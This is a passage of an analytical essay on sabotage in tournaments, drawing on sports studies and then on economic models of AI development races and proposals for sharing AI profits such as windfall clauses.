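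Garicano and Palacios-Huerta (2005), in *Sabotage in Tournaments: Making the Beautiful Game a Bit Less Beautiful*, compared teams' behaviour in the league before and after the change. As a control, they used the same teams in a competition whose incentives had not changed. If Spanish football had become rougher for some other reason, it should have done so in both competitions. After the change, league teams attacked more but also committed substantially more sabotage, and scoring stayed the same. Teams that were ahead became more cautious.

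Del Corral, Prieto-Rodríguez and Simmons (2010), in *The Effect of Incentives on Sabotage*, objected to Garicano and Palacios-Huerta's choice of seasons. Garicano and Palacios-Huerta had compared fouls and yellow cards in 1994/95 with those in 1998/99. By the later season, FIFA had made a tackle from behind punishable by dismissal, which might explain some of the change in cards. The control competition should remove much of this problem, since the new rule would presumably affect its matches too.

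Del Corral and colleagues instead compared red cards in the last season under the old points system with those in the first season under the new one. Most of the teams and players were the same, and no other rule changed. A red card hurts a team far more than a yellow card because the team must play on with one player fewer.

| Dismissals per match, by the score at the time | 1994/95 (two points) | 1995/96 (three points) |
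|---|---|---|
| Player's team was losing | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Scores were level | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Player's team was winning | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Total | 0.39 | 0.45 |

Dismissals from leading teams almost doubled, while those from trailing teams fell. Part of this could be because teams that spend more time in the lead have more time to commit fouls while leading. But del Corral and colleagues still found the increase among leading teams after controlling for how long each score lasted, the stage of the match, local rivalries and crowd size.

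This comparison had no control competition, so stricter refereeing in 1995/96 could explain some of the increase in the total. It wouldn't easily explain why leading teams received more red cards and trailing teams fewer, so that pattern is better evidence for Lazear's mechanism than the increase in the total. The two Spanish studies are more convincing together than either is alone, since one has a control competition and the other compares adjacent seasons.

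Football leagues seem to have gained little of what they wanted from a wider prize spread. Del Corral and colleagues report that average goals per match did not change after England's earlier switch to three points for a win. In Portugal, the favourites scored more after the change, but weaker teams defended more and scored less. According to Varela-Quintana, del Corral and Prieto-Rodriguez, theory and recent evidence suggest that three points for a win leads home teams to play more defensively. They tested this using line-ups and cards, comparing the French and Italian leagues (the treatment group) with the German and Spanish leagues (the control group).

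For a league that wants goals, this comes close to Lazear's case for compression. Returning to two points for a win should reduce both attacking effort and fouling, and the Spanish result suggests that the number of goals would stay about the same. That assumes narrowing the spread would reverse the effects of widening it, but defensive habits learnt under the three-point rule might persist.

### Prize money and accidents in motor racing

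Becker and Huselid (1992), in *The Incentive Effects of Tournament Compensation Systems*, studied 28 races from the 1990 season of NASCAR, the American stock-car series. Race promoters set their own prizes, so the study could compare races with different prize spreads but many of the same drivers. The spread, measured as the difference between the average prize for the top 20 finishers and the average prize for everyone else, ranged from about $8,000 to more than $21,000.

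Drivers performed better as the prize spread rose towards its average of $11,400, but widening it further added almost nothing. Becker and Huselid suggest that drivers and cars had reached their limits.

Becker and Huselid measured dangerous driving by counting caution laps, which drivers complete at reduced speed, without overtaking, while officials clear debris from the track. Across all 28 races, the prize spread had no relationship with the number of caution laps. In races with very wide spreads, above about $14,200, each extra $1,000 went with about 4.5 more caution laps, compared with an average of about 40 per race. Below that level, each extra $1,000 went with about 5.5 fewer.

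Becker and Huselid advise readers to treat the safety results very cautiously. Only three races had spreads above about $13,000, so the apparent danger of very large prizes is based on three events at most. The effect also weakened considerably when they added the Daytona race, which had by far the largest purse and which they had otherwise left out. If the figures are right, they strongly support compressing the largest prizes. Drivers were already performing as well as they could, so a narrower spread would have prevented accidents without slowing anyone down.

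Caution laps are a poor measure of sabotage. A driver who takes a corner too fast endangers himself as well as his rivals, and may not want to harm them. Chowdhury and Gürtler also separate risk-taking from sabotage, because only sabotage requires a victim. Smaller gaps between prizes might still make racing safer, but the benefit would come from less recklessness, which Lazear's model doesn't cover.

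Promoters may not want fewer crashes anyway. Becker and Huselid point out that spectators enjoy the excitement, so an accident that is bad for the drivers may raise ticket sales. Such a promoter resembles the employer in Harbring and Irlenbusch's model, who keeps the prize spread wide because much of the loss falls on somebody else.

### When the cost of sabotage changes

In judo, a competitor can break up an opponent's attack by unsportsmanlike means. A 2009 rule change in effect let competitors do this once without penalty. In a sample of 1,422 world-championship fights, this form of sabotage became much more common after the change. Weaker competitors were more likely to use it, and they used it more against stronger opponents. Theory predicts much the same pattern, and students in the laboratory behaved similarly when they undercounted the best workers' envelopes.

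The rule change reduced the penalty for sabotage but did not change the value of a medal. The judo results are therefore good evidence that competitors consider the penalty when deciding whether to sabotage, and they support penalties as a remedy. They can't show whether competitors respond as strongly to the prize spread, as the simplified version of Lazear's model predicts.

Harsher penalties and closer monitoring have had less clear effects on sabotage. Del Corral and colleagues report that after a tackle from behind became punishable by dismissal in English football, red cards did not increase but yellow cards did, which suggests that players switched to lesser offences. In North American ice hockey, adding a second referee to some games did not reduce the number of recorded fouls. Players may have ignored the extra referee, or they may have committed fewer fouls while the officials caught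 more of them, and we can't tell which from the count alone.

The same difficulty affects every study that uses fouls to measure sabotage, because foul records depend on what referees notice and how severely they judge it, as well as on what players do. Del Corral and colleagues assume that the number of punished offences rises and falls with the total number committed. This is reasonable over two neighbouring seasons, but less so when officials or rules change.

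A foul also differs from sabotage at work because the rules set a penalty for it in advance. A defender who pulls down an attacker in front of the referee may accept a yellow card to prevent a goal. An employee who deletes a colleague's file has no such list of penalties and usually hopes that nobody will find out. Evidence from sport is therefore fairly informative about how people sabotage when they know the penalty, but much less so about how they behave when discovery could end a career.

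### Equal chances and equal prizes

Contests can be equal in their prizes or in each contestant's chance of winning. More equal prizes give contestants less to fight over, but more equal chances can give them more reason to fight, because a small advantage is more likely to decide the result.

Suppose Ana expects to produce 20 units more than Ben, luck is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 units for each, and the prize spread is £60,000. Ana will probably win whatever Ben does. If a handicap removes her lead, each extra unit that either of them produces has a much larger effect on their chance of winning.

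| | Ana 20 units ahead | Handicap makes them level | Level, with a smaller spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize spread | £60,000 | £60,000 | £22,000 |
| Ana's chance of winning | 92% | 50% | 50% |
| Ben's gain from taking one unit from Ana | £623 | £1,693 | £621 |

The handicap nearly triples what Ana and Ben can each gain by sabotaging the other. An organiser would have to cut the prize spread by almost two thirds to level the contest without increasing the temptation to sabotage. The handicap also encourages work, but the smaller spread discourages it.

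In British handicap races, the stronger horses carry extra weight so that the field finishes closer together. Brown and Chowdhury found that handicaps made sabotage more likely. The direction of this effect agrees with the model, but closeness may not account for all of it, because handicap races may also differ from other races in the quality of the horses and the size of the prizes.

Chowdhury and Gürtler raise the same concern about affirmative action, which can make a contest more even by helping disadvantaged candidates. An organiser may hesitate to use it if it also increases sabotage. People may still value equal chances for reasons of fairness, and equal chances can bring out more effort, so the horse-racing result is not an argument against them. But an organiser who makes a contest more even should expect more sabotage as well as more effort, and may need heavier penalties or a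 smaller prize spread.

This distinction also matters when choosing whether to help a weaker contestant catch up or compensate them for losing. Suppose Ben is well behind. Training him makes the result less certain and increases what both contestants can gain from sabotage. Paying him more if he loses reduces that gain. The two policies therefore have opposite effects on sabotage, even if they cost the same and both look generous to Ben. If Ben would still have little chance of winning after training, the training won't change either person's incentives much.

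### Rival companies and political candidates

Companies and politicians compete without an employer who can adjust their prizes, and some of them sabotage each other. Chowdhury and Gürtler recount that in the 1890s, John Patterson's National Cash Register Company employed men to follow rival firms' salesmen from shop to shop and persuade customers to cancel the orders they had just placed. Their job was to keep the market open until Patterson's company could sell its own machines, and they did not have to sell anything themselves.

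Other attacks on a rival are harder to condemn. The soup maker Progresso ran advertisements saying that its competitor Campbell's sold 95 soups containing the flavour enhancer monosodium glutamate. Chowdhury and Gürtler report that Campbell's soup sales in the United States fell by 4 to 5 per cent as a result. This fits their definition of sabotage, because Progresso paid to damage a rival's performance. But the advertisements may also have helped customers who wanted to know what was in their soup. A manager who compresses pay within a company can usually assume that sabotage is wasteful, but that assumption is less safe when contestants compete by telling the public about each other's faults.

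Negative campaigning in elections raises the same problem, since an attack on an opponent may be true and useful to voters. But elections let researchers study prizes that no employer controls, because a law can make office less valuable. A governor limited to two terms has less to win than one who can keep running for re-election. In *Can term limits reduce political sabotage?*, Minchuk and Raveh (2025) ask whether term limits reduce negative campaigning in races for governor.

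Term limits can also change who stands for office. When a popular governor who would have been the clear favourite has to leave, two newcomers may compete on nearly equal terms. The limit then reduces the prize, which should discourage the candidates from attacking each other, but it also makes the race closer, which should encourage attacks. A comparison of campaigns with and without term limits would mix these two effects unless it controlled for how close each race was.

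## What models of AI races say about sharing the prize

Nobody has yet reduced the prize in a real AI race to see what changes, so the evidence comes from mathematical models. In most of them, contestants get ahead by neglecting safety or deploying a system too early, which endangers everyone, rather than by damaging a rival's work. The models still bear on whether sharing the gains would reduce sabotage, because both sabotage and neglecting safety become more tempting as the gap between winning and losing grows.

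### Enmity as a prize spread

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced a model that many later ones extend. Several teams compete to develop the first powerful AI. Each has a certain capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI succeeds with probability 0.7 and otherwise causes a disaster for every team.

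Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets $1-E$, where $E$ is enmity. Winning instead of losing to a rival is therefore worth $E$, which makes enmity the counterpart of the prize spread. A team doesn't mind who wins if $E=0$, but at $E=1$ the contest is winner-take-all and a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and each capability is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and $\mu$. A large $\mu$ means that skill matters more than taking risks. If a team lowers its safety level $z$ slightly, its chance of winning rises by $1/\mu$ times the reduction, and winning instead of losing is worth $zE$. Against this, the team is more likely to cause a disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is one time in $n$ with $n$ teams. The gain and the cost balance when

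$$z = \frac{\mu}{nE},$$

and teams choose full safety if this comes to more than 1. With two teams, $\mu = 1$ and $E = 1$, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Halving enmity removes the danger completely. With five teams, halving it lowers the chance of disaster only from 80 to 60 per cent.

Enmity can have causes other than money, since a government may fear what a rival could do with the power it gained by winning, or may simply be hostile to the rival. Armstrong and colleagues suggest remedies that include building trust, sharing technologies or discoveries, merging projects and agreeing on common aims. Only some of these compress the prize spread, and a share of the profits would do little to reassure a government that fears conquest.

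The model also makes compression look less harmful than it was for Lazear's employer, because teams can't raise their capability by working harder, so there is no productive effort to lose. At zero enmity, all the teams take full precautions and one of them still builds the AI, whereas in Lazear's model nobody works when the prize spread is zero.

### A pledge to give the prize away

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a windfall clause to this model. Every firm pledges to give a fraction $\tau$ of the prize to good causes if it wins. "Donation enmity", $d$, represents the firms' opinion of those causes. It is 0 if a firm values the donation as much as the money, and 1 if the donation is no better to the firm than a disaster.

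With the pledge, the winner's payoff from a safe AI is $1-\tau d$, and the gap between winning and losing shrinks from $E$ to $(1-\tau)E$. But firms weigh that gap against what a disaster would cost them, and the pledge can reduce that too. Their behaviour therefore depends on the ratio of the two, or effective enmity:

$$\frac{(1-\tau)E}{1-\tau d}.$$

When enmity is 0.5 and firms pledge half the prize, effective enmity falls to 0.25 if they value the donation fully, to about 0.42 if $d$ is 0.8, and not at all if $d$ is 1. In the last case, firms are no more careful even though the gap between winning and losing has halved, because they have half as much to gain by cutting corners but also half as much to lose in a disaster. Compression failed for the same reason when an employer's only punishment for sabotage was to take away the prize.

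A pledge therefore makes firms safer only to the extent that they value what the money is used for. Bova and colleagues note that this depends on how the clause allocates the money, for example on whether all competitors have an equal say.

In the main example, two firms with enmity of 0.5 learn each other's capabilities before choosing how safe to be, and the chance of disaster is 23 per cent. Pledging the whole prize removes the danger, and both firms are better off on average if $d$ is below about 0.42. Firms will give up more to make a more dangerous race safe. If enmity is 1, the chance of disaster is 42 per cent and the firms would accept a $d$ of up to about 0.71.

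Even a firm that already knows it is ahead may want to sign. Suppose the leader would otherwise choose a safety level of 0.5, and $d$ is 0.4. A pledge of 62.5 per cent of the prize is just enough to make full safety its best choice. Full safety doubles its chance of having a prize, so its expected payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.75 even though it gives most of the prize away.

These results assume that the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, and that the winner then pays. They also still assume that capability is fixed, so pledging all its profits can't slow a firm down in this model, because its capability doesn't depend on how hard it works.

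### How much the loser would need

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reached a more demanding result about the size of the share. Two players compete to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all the cognitive work that people do. Deployment costs $I$ and is safe with probability $p$. If it is safe, it produces a prize $V$, of which the follower gets a share $S$ and the leader keeps the rest. If it is unsafe, both players lose $D$. Their expected payoffs are

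$$\text{leader: } (1-S)pV-(1-p)D-I, \qquad \text{follower: } SpV-(1-p)D.$$

The expected loss from catastrophe, $(1-p)D$, appears in both payoffs and cancels out when a player compares them. A player who expects the rival to deploy otherwise will therefore deploy first once $V$ exceeds

$$\frac{I}{(1-2S)p},$$

however terrible the catastrophe would be. But deploying brings the leader an expected gain only if $V$ exceeds

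$$\frac{I+(1-p)D}{(1-S)p}.$$

Between these two values, a player deploys at an expected loss because it would expect to lose more if the rival deployed. Suppose $I$ is 10, $p$ is 0.9, $D$ is 1,000 and the follower gets none of the prize. If $V$ is 100, the leader expects to lose 20 and the follower 100, so each tries to be the leader.

Sharing the prize removes this range once the two thresholds are equal. Setting them equal and cancelling $p$ gives $I(1-S) = (1-2S)\,[I+(1-p)D]$, and solving for $S$ gives

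$$S = \frac{(1-p)D}{I+2(1-p)D}.$$

With these numbers, $S$ is 100/210, or 0.476, close to an equal split. Tan obtains the same formula in a different way, by setting the threshold for deploying first equal to the value at which the two players together break even. The two methods agree because when leading and following are both worth zero, the players' combined payoff is also zero. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) uses the same payoffs to derive a condition for deploying at an expected loss, which also rearranges to this share.

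The next table applies the formulas to other shares.

| Follower's share $S$ | A player deploys first if $V$ exceeds | The leader breaks even at | Both players together break even at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 122 | 233 |
| 0.2 | 19 | 153 | 233 |
| 0.4 | 56 | 204 | 233 |
| 0.476 | 233 | 233 | 233 |
| 0.49 | 556 | 240 | 233 |

Modest sharing achieves little here, since giving the follower a fifth of the prize raises the threshold for deploying first only from 11 to 19. It even widens the range in which the leader deploys at a loss, because the leader's break-even point rises faster. But part of that loss is just money passed to the rival, so the last column measures harm better. By that measure, the range of harmful deployments shrinks steadily as the follower's share grows.

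A share above 0.476 delays deployments that would benefit both players. At an exactly equal split, neither player wants to deploy first, because the follower gets the same half without incurring $I$. Tan considers some excess delay a useful buffer, since nobody can observe $p$ or $D$. But the threshold more than doubles as the share rises from 0.476 to 0.49, so negotiators who wanted only a modest buffer would find it hard to choose the right share.

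The required share is smaller when less is at stake in a catastrophe. If $D$ is 100 instead of 1,000, the share falls to one third. It also depends on what each player expects the other to do. Suppose $V$ is 150. If Ana expects Ben to deploy whenever she doesn't, she will hold back only if the share is above about 0.463. If she expects him to wait as long as she does, waiting gives her zero instead of exposing her to the danger he creates. Deploying is then worth 25 to her without sharing and −2 if the follower gets a share of 0.2, so that share is enough to make her wait.

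Tan assumes a race already under way, in which players take the rival's acceleration for granted. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, instead let two states choose whether to pause or to race with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. The severity of the catastrophe matters in their model because the states can avoid it if both pause. They find that when the winner's advantage is smaller, a less severe catastrophe is enough to make a mutual pause stable. Sharing the prize therefore helps in both models, but how much sharing is needed depends heavily on how far the rivals trust each other to wait.

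Sharing the prize can also make penalties more practical. Tan calculates that with no sharing, a regulator could delay deployment until both players together break even by making whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for $2D$, twice each player's loss from a global catastrophe. Tan accepts that nobody could post that much as collateral. In the example, the liability is 2,000 with no sharing, but the same formula would require only 320 if the follower received 40 per cent of the prize.

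### The motive that sharing leaves

So far both players have agreed on how safe a deployment would be. If Ana thinks her system is safer than Ben's, she has a reason to go first that has nothing to do with the prize.

Suppose she thinks a deployment has a 0.9 chance of being safe if she does it and a 0.8 chance if he does, with $V$ at 100 and $D$ at 1,000. Without sharing, she expects $90-100=-10$ if she deploys and $-200$ if he does, before subtracting the cost of deployment. Deploying instead of him is therefore worth 190 to her. With equal sharing, she expects $45-100=-55$ if she deploys and $40-200=-160$ if he does, so deploying instead of him is still worth 105.

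Writing $p_A$ and $p_B$ for the two chances, her gain is

$$[(1-S)p_A-Sp_B]V+(p_A-p_B)D.$$

The share affects only the first term, the part of her gain that comes from the prize. Equal sharing cuts this term from 90 to 5, but the second term, which Tan calls the "saviour premium", stays at 100. With these beliefs and no sharing, Ana would rather deploy a worthless system than let Ben deploy his. This motive grows stronger the worse she thinks a catastrophe would be, so the people most worried about AI may be the most eager to deploy it first.

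Ben may believe the same about Ana. They can't both be right about whose system is safer, but each will race as if their own is. Tan reads public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI as examples of this reasoning. Such statements are weak evidence of a company's motives, because a developer interested only in profit would also have good reason to make them.

### When slower work is a gain

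Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantified the pressure a prize creates. In the model, three labs go through a takeoff period, which starts with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. Using more ends the period sooner but leaves less time for safety research, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. If they survive, each lab keeps a basic stake and one also wins a prize. Labs that finish earlier are more likely to win it.

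Gan measures the pressure to race as the reduction in danger that would persuade a lab to accept one more month of delay. For a racing lab this is 8.3 per cent a month, in units of cumulative hazard. Of that, 7.5 points come from the contest for the prize, 0.5 from each lab counting only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, and 0.25 from ordinary impatience. Under a rule that set the same pace for all three labs in their joint interest, a reduction of only 0.25 per cent would be enough to justify a month of delay.

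The prize in this model equals the prize spread, because the losers keep only their basic stake. With the original spread, the winner ends up with two thirds of the industry's value and the others with a sixth each. Halving the spread without changing the total gives the winner half and the others a quarter each.

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
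|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Prize spread halved | 8.4% | about 29 months | 49% |
| Prize doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Making a head start half as decisive has the same effect as halving the spread, since what matters is the product of the two.

The employer in Lazear's model would count the fall in research as lost productive effort and weigh it against the reduction in sabotage. In Gan's model, the fall in research produces the benefit. One of the labs wins the prize whatever the pace, so if they all slow down together, the only loss is delay, and the extra time makes each lab safer. Halving the prize spread reduces the danger slightly more than raising every lab's safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing power. That increase leaves the chance of catastrophe at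 54 per cent, because the labs respond by racing faster.

The contest's share of the pressure is less certain than these figures suggest. Gan assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, then chose the contest strength that would explain it. The 7.5 points were therefore calculated as a remainder rather than measured. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

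The share of the danger due to the contest also depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first eliminates 91 per cent of the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. Removing it when each lab already counts all the danger it adds eliminates only 39 per cent. The average of the two is 65 per cent, but it falls to 44 per cent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

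Extra contestants weaken the motive for sabotage, as Konrad argued, but more labs make the race faster in Gan's main calculations. The reduction in danger needed to justify a month's delay rises from 5.0 per cent with two labs to 10.6 per cent with four.

People who value speed object that slower progress also does harm. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which argued that a pause by one country would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China". Gan's results support the point about China, which is an argument against restraint by one side. If only one lab slows to the common rule's pace, danger across the industry falls by just 27 per cent of the reduction that the rule would bring. A sharing agreement that covers both rivals avoids this problem, but one that covers only American labs would leave the prize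 spread between them and a Chinese developer as wide as before.

The objection about delayed innovation is harder to answer. Gan leaves out what customers and patients would gain from more capable AI, and counts delay only as a loss to the labs of 0.25 per cent a month. Halving the prize spread adds 11 months of delay, which therefore costs the labs less than 3 per cent of their value. Tan argues that we can recover the gains forgone through delay but cannot recover from ruin. That is true of an economy, but not of patients who die before a treatment arrives.

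How much weight this objection deserves depends on how dangerous full speed would be and whether safety research makes progress while the labs wait. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent, the common rule lowers it by 21 percentage points. If the chance is 75 per cent, the rule lowers it by 69 points. If safety research makes no progress, delay only prolongs the dangerous period, and in Gan's model the labs would then not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

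### Sharing discoveries instead of money

A leader could also share knowledge with a laggard. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a race in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology. Stafford and Trager compare this to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear power and agree not to build a bomb. About 40 countries could develop nuclear weapons, and nine have done so, though alliances also helped to limit the number.

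Sharing knowledge can succeed where money fails because it keeps the laggard's threat to resume racing credible. If the leader makes regular payments, it will stop once it is too far ahead for the laggard to catch up. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal. A single large payment fails because the laggard can take the money and keep racing. A laggard that keeps receiving discoveries stays close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks its promise, so the leader has a continuing reason to keep it.

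The bargain depends on the gap between the leader and the laggard. When short-term advances bring small benefits, the leader can persuade the laggard to stay out of the race if the laggard is far enough behind. Stafford and Trager find that when both short-term advances and final victory are very valuable, the laggard must be close enough to force the leader to make a deal. Under some conditions the gap must be neither too small nor too large. The bargain can work even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

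But sharing discoveries also makes the race closer, which gives both sides more reason to take risks or sabotage each other. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.4 gives a safety level of 0.8. If the leader shares enough to halve its lead, enmity must also halve to keep the safety level at 0.8. If enmity stays the same, the safety level falls to 0.4. Sharing discoveries is therefore safer when it comes with a real commitment from the laggard than when it only helps the laggard catch up.

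Complete sharing would avoid this difficulty. Gan shows that if every lab published each capability finding immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. Delaying publication would again give the publishing lab a head start, and keeping any research private would also restore some of the competition.

### Adding sabotage to a shared prize

Root (2026) models sabotage between the United States and China in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study from the American research organisation RAND. Root starts with a single-round prisoner's dilemma. Both economies grow most if the two countries cooperate, but each country does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does, so both choose sabotage. Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes, and finds that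 each makes the rivalry less stable. Adding shared dangers such as misuse or loss of control can create conditions for cooperation.

None of these additions changes how the two countries divide the gains, and no published model of an AI race appears to include both sabotage and a variable prize. Experiments have the same gap. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play a race game that other researchers had already tried with people, in which players choose each round between safe development and faster, unsafe development. The treatments vary the risk that unsafe choices wipe out the winner's earnings, but the prize is always 100 and players cannot harm a rival's progress.

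Combining the two parts takes only one step. If the winner keeps $(1-S)V$ and the loser gets $SV$, the prize spread is

$$(1-2S)V.$$

In the simplified version of Lazear's model, sabotage is proportional to the spread. A loser's share of 0.2 cuts the spread to 60 per cent of the prize, so sabotage and effort both fall by 40 per cent compared with a winner-take-all contest. An equal split eliminates sabotage. The drop in effort is harmful if faster progress is good, but helpful if the dangers of speed outweigh its benefits.

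The 40 per cent figure depends on how costly sabotage is and what it competes with. If sabotage and productive work draw on the same hours, and the other conditions of Chen's result hold, a loser's share of 0.2 might not reduce sabotage at all. If sabotage is a yes-or-no decision, as in Root's first game, the same share might stop it completely. Suppose an act of sabotage raises a country's chance of winning by 10 percentage points, the prize is worth 100 and the act costs 7. Sabotage is worthwhile when the loser gets nothing, but not once the loser's share exceeds 0.15. In Harbring and Irlenbusch's laboratory contests, halving the widest spread removed only about a third of the extra sabotage that the spread had caused, so the simple proportional rule may somewhat overstate how much sharing the prize reduces sabotage.

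Sabotage is also less clearly a pure waste among AI labs than it was inside a firm. In Gan's model, if one of the three labs slows almost to a halt, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. Someone who thinks speed is dangerous might therefore see some benefit in sabotage that delays a rival. But sabotage could set back safety research as easily as capability research, and the victim might retaliate.

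Beliefs about safety also weaken the effect of sharing on sabotage. The table shows how much Ana gains if she, rather than Ben, deploys, before subtracting the cost of deployment, with $V$ at 100 and $D$ at 1,000.

| Ana's view of safety | No sharing | Loser gets 0.2 | Equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both systems 0.9 | 90 | 54 | 0 |
| Her system 0.9, his 0.8 | 190 | 156 | 105 |

If her sabotage is proportional to this gain, a loser's share of 0.2 reduces it by 40 per cent when she trusts Ben's system as much as her own, but by only 18 per cent when she thinks his is more dangerous. In the second case, even an equal split reduces her sabotage by less than half. Convincing her that his system is as safe as hers would reduce it more, without any sharing, by lowering her gain from 190 to 90.

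## What benefit-sharing proposals would change for rival developers and states

In Tan's model of a race to deploy AI, the rival that comes second receives part of the winner's gains. Most real proposals for sharing those gains would instead give the money to poorer countries, displaced workers or the public at large. There may be good reasons for that, but it would lower the winner's prize without raising the loser's.

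Suppose Ana and Ben run rival AI companies and compete for a prize of 100. Of this, 60 is revenue that the winner could hand over, and 40 is control or security, which is much harder to transfer. If the loser gets nothing, the prize spread is 100. If both have promised the loser 30 per cent of the revenue, the winner ends up with 82 and the loser with 18, so the spread falls to 64. If both have instead promised that 18 to outsiders, the loser still gets nothing, so the spread falls only to 82.

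It also matters who makes the promise. The table shows how much each of them gains by winning instead of losing.

| Who promises 18, and to whom | Ana's spread | Ben's spread |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 100 |
| Ana, to outsiders | 82 | 100 |
| Both, to outsiders | 82 | 82 |
| Ana, to Ben | 82 | 82 |
| Both, to each other | 64 | 64 |

If Ana alone promises money to outsiders, Ben has as much reason as ever to sabotage her. If she promises it to Ben, he loses less when she wins, so he has less reason to sabotage her. This gives her a selfish reason to promise money to a rival that she doesn't have for promising it to outsiders.

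A fund that pays everyone in the world, including the rival's citizens, has the same effect as one that pays only outsiders. If both sides contribute on the same terms, each side's citizens receive the same amount whoever wins, so the spread stays at 82.

### Three proposals

The best-known proposal is the windfall clause, which O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues designed for AI companies in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, is a broader survey. Michel Justen's essay *Sharing the AI Windfall* (2024) considers what the United States could offer other countries in return for commitments on security.

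| | Windfall clause | International benefit-sharing | Sharing for security commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | AI companies that sign | AI companies and the states that host them | The United States government |
| Who receives | Humanity broadly, through a fund or trust | Mainly low- and middle-income countries | Allies, members of a coalition, possibly competitors |
| What they share | Part of extremely large profits | Computing power, data and expertise; access to AI systems; or money | Money, monitored access to AI, military protection, a say in decisions |
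| When | Once annual profits pass a set share of the world economy | Some help now, larger schemes after negotiation | Possibly in stages, as each side keeps its word |
| What binds the payer | A contract with the fund | Little so far | Treaties, inspections and agreed penalties |

The windfall clause works like a set of tax brackets. In the illustrative version, a company owes nothing on profits below 0.1 per cent of gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. It owes 1 per cent on profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of gross world product, 20 per cent on those between 1 and 10 per cent, and 50 per cent on anything above that. In an example from O'Keefe and colleagues, a company that makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion, would owe about $488 billion, just under a tenth of its profits.

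A tenth of the revenue in Ana and Ben's contest is 6, so if both signed, their spread would fall only from 100 to 94. Even a company with profits of 20 per cent of gross world product would owe only about a third of those profits, reducing the spread to about 80. No company has come close to that share. Apple's profits in 2018 were about 0.06 per cent of gross world product, and Saudi Aramco was the only firm profitable enough to have owed anything.

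Calling this a failure would be unfair, because the clause is mainly meant to help people who lose their jobs to AI and to limit inequality. A shorter paper by O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), also called *The Windfall Clause*, does suggest that paying people in other countries could reduce adversarial competition for the benefits of AI. That seems right for countries that would otherwise get nothing, but much less so for the few that hope to win. The 2020 report also argues that governments would be less likely to seize a company that had promised to share its profits. A developer therefore has a reason to pay outsiders who can harm it, even though they aren't in the race.

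Dennis and colleagues come closer to Lazear's argument. They write that credible sharing would make losing seem less harmful, so a state might do better by investing less in AI and accepting its share than by entering a risky race. But they are writing about states that are not yet at the front. They consider sharing with a direct competitor mainly where the United States has already gained an extremely dominant position and wants to reassure the others. Such sharing would reduce sabotage during the race only if competitors already expected it.

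Justen distinguishes benefit-sharing, which leaves the balance of power roughly as it was, from power-sharing, which strengthens the recipient. Power-sharing could mean giving another state a leading AI model or a veto over how developers use it. Justen doubts that benefits alone would persuade China to stop developing extremely advanced AI. In the example, power-sharing transfers part of the 40 units of control. If the winner gives the loser 10 units of control as well as 18 of revenue, the winner ends up with 72 and the loser with 28, and the spread falls to 44.

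Some sharing could make rivalry worse, because a deal that benefits allies can leave a rival with more to lose by coming second. Justen suggests offering money and protection to places such as Taiwan that supply essential parts for AI, in exchange for secure supplies and tighter export controls on competitors. Suppose Ben's side would have earned 10 from its own AI even after losing, and the controls take that away. Its spread then rises from 90 to 100.

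### What companies and governments had adopted by late 2026

On 18 October 2026 Anthropic said it would put 5 per cent of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund if stockholders approved. Rao (2026), in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*, describes 5 per cent as a minimum. According to Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026), in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, the fund might give to non-profits or pay "specific populations", but will not support lobbying or political giving. OpenAI was also outlining plans, but neither company had decided who would choose the beneficiaries. Elon Musk has pledged shares in SpaceX, which also develops AI, to children across the United States, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's 'Public Good' Share Pledge Contrasts With Elon Musk's SpaceX Stock Price* (2026).

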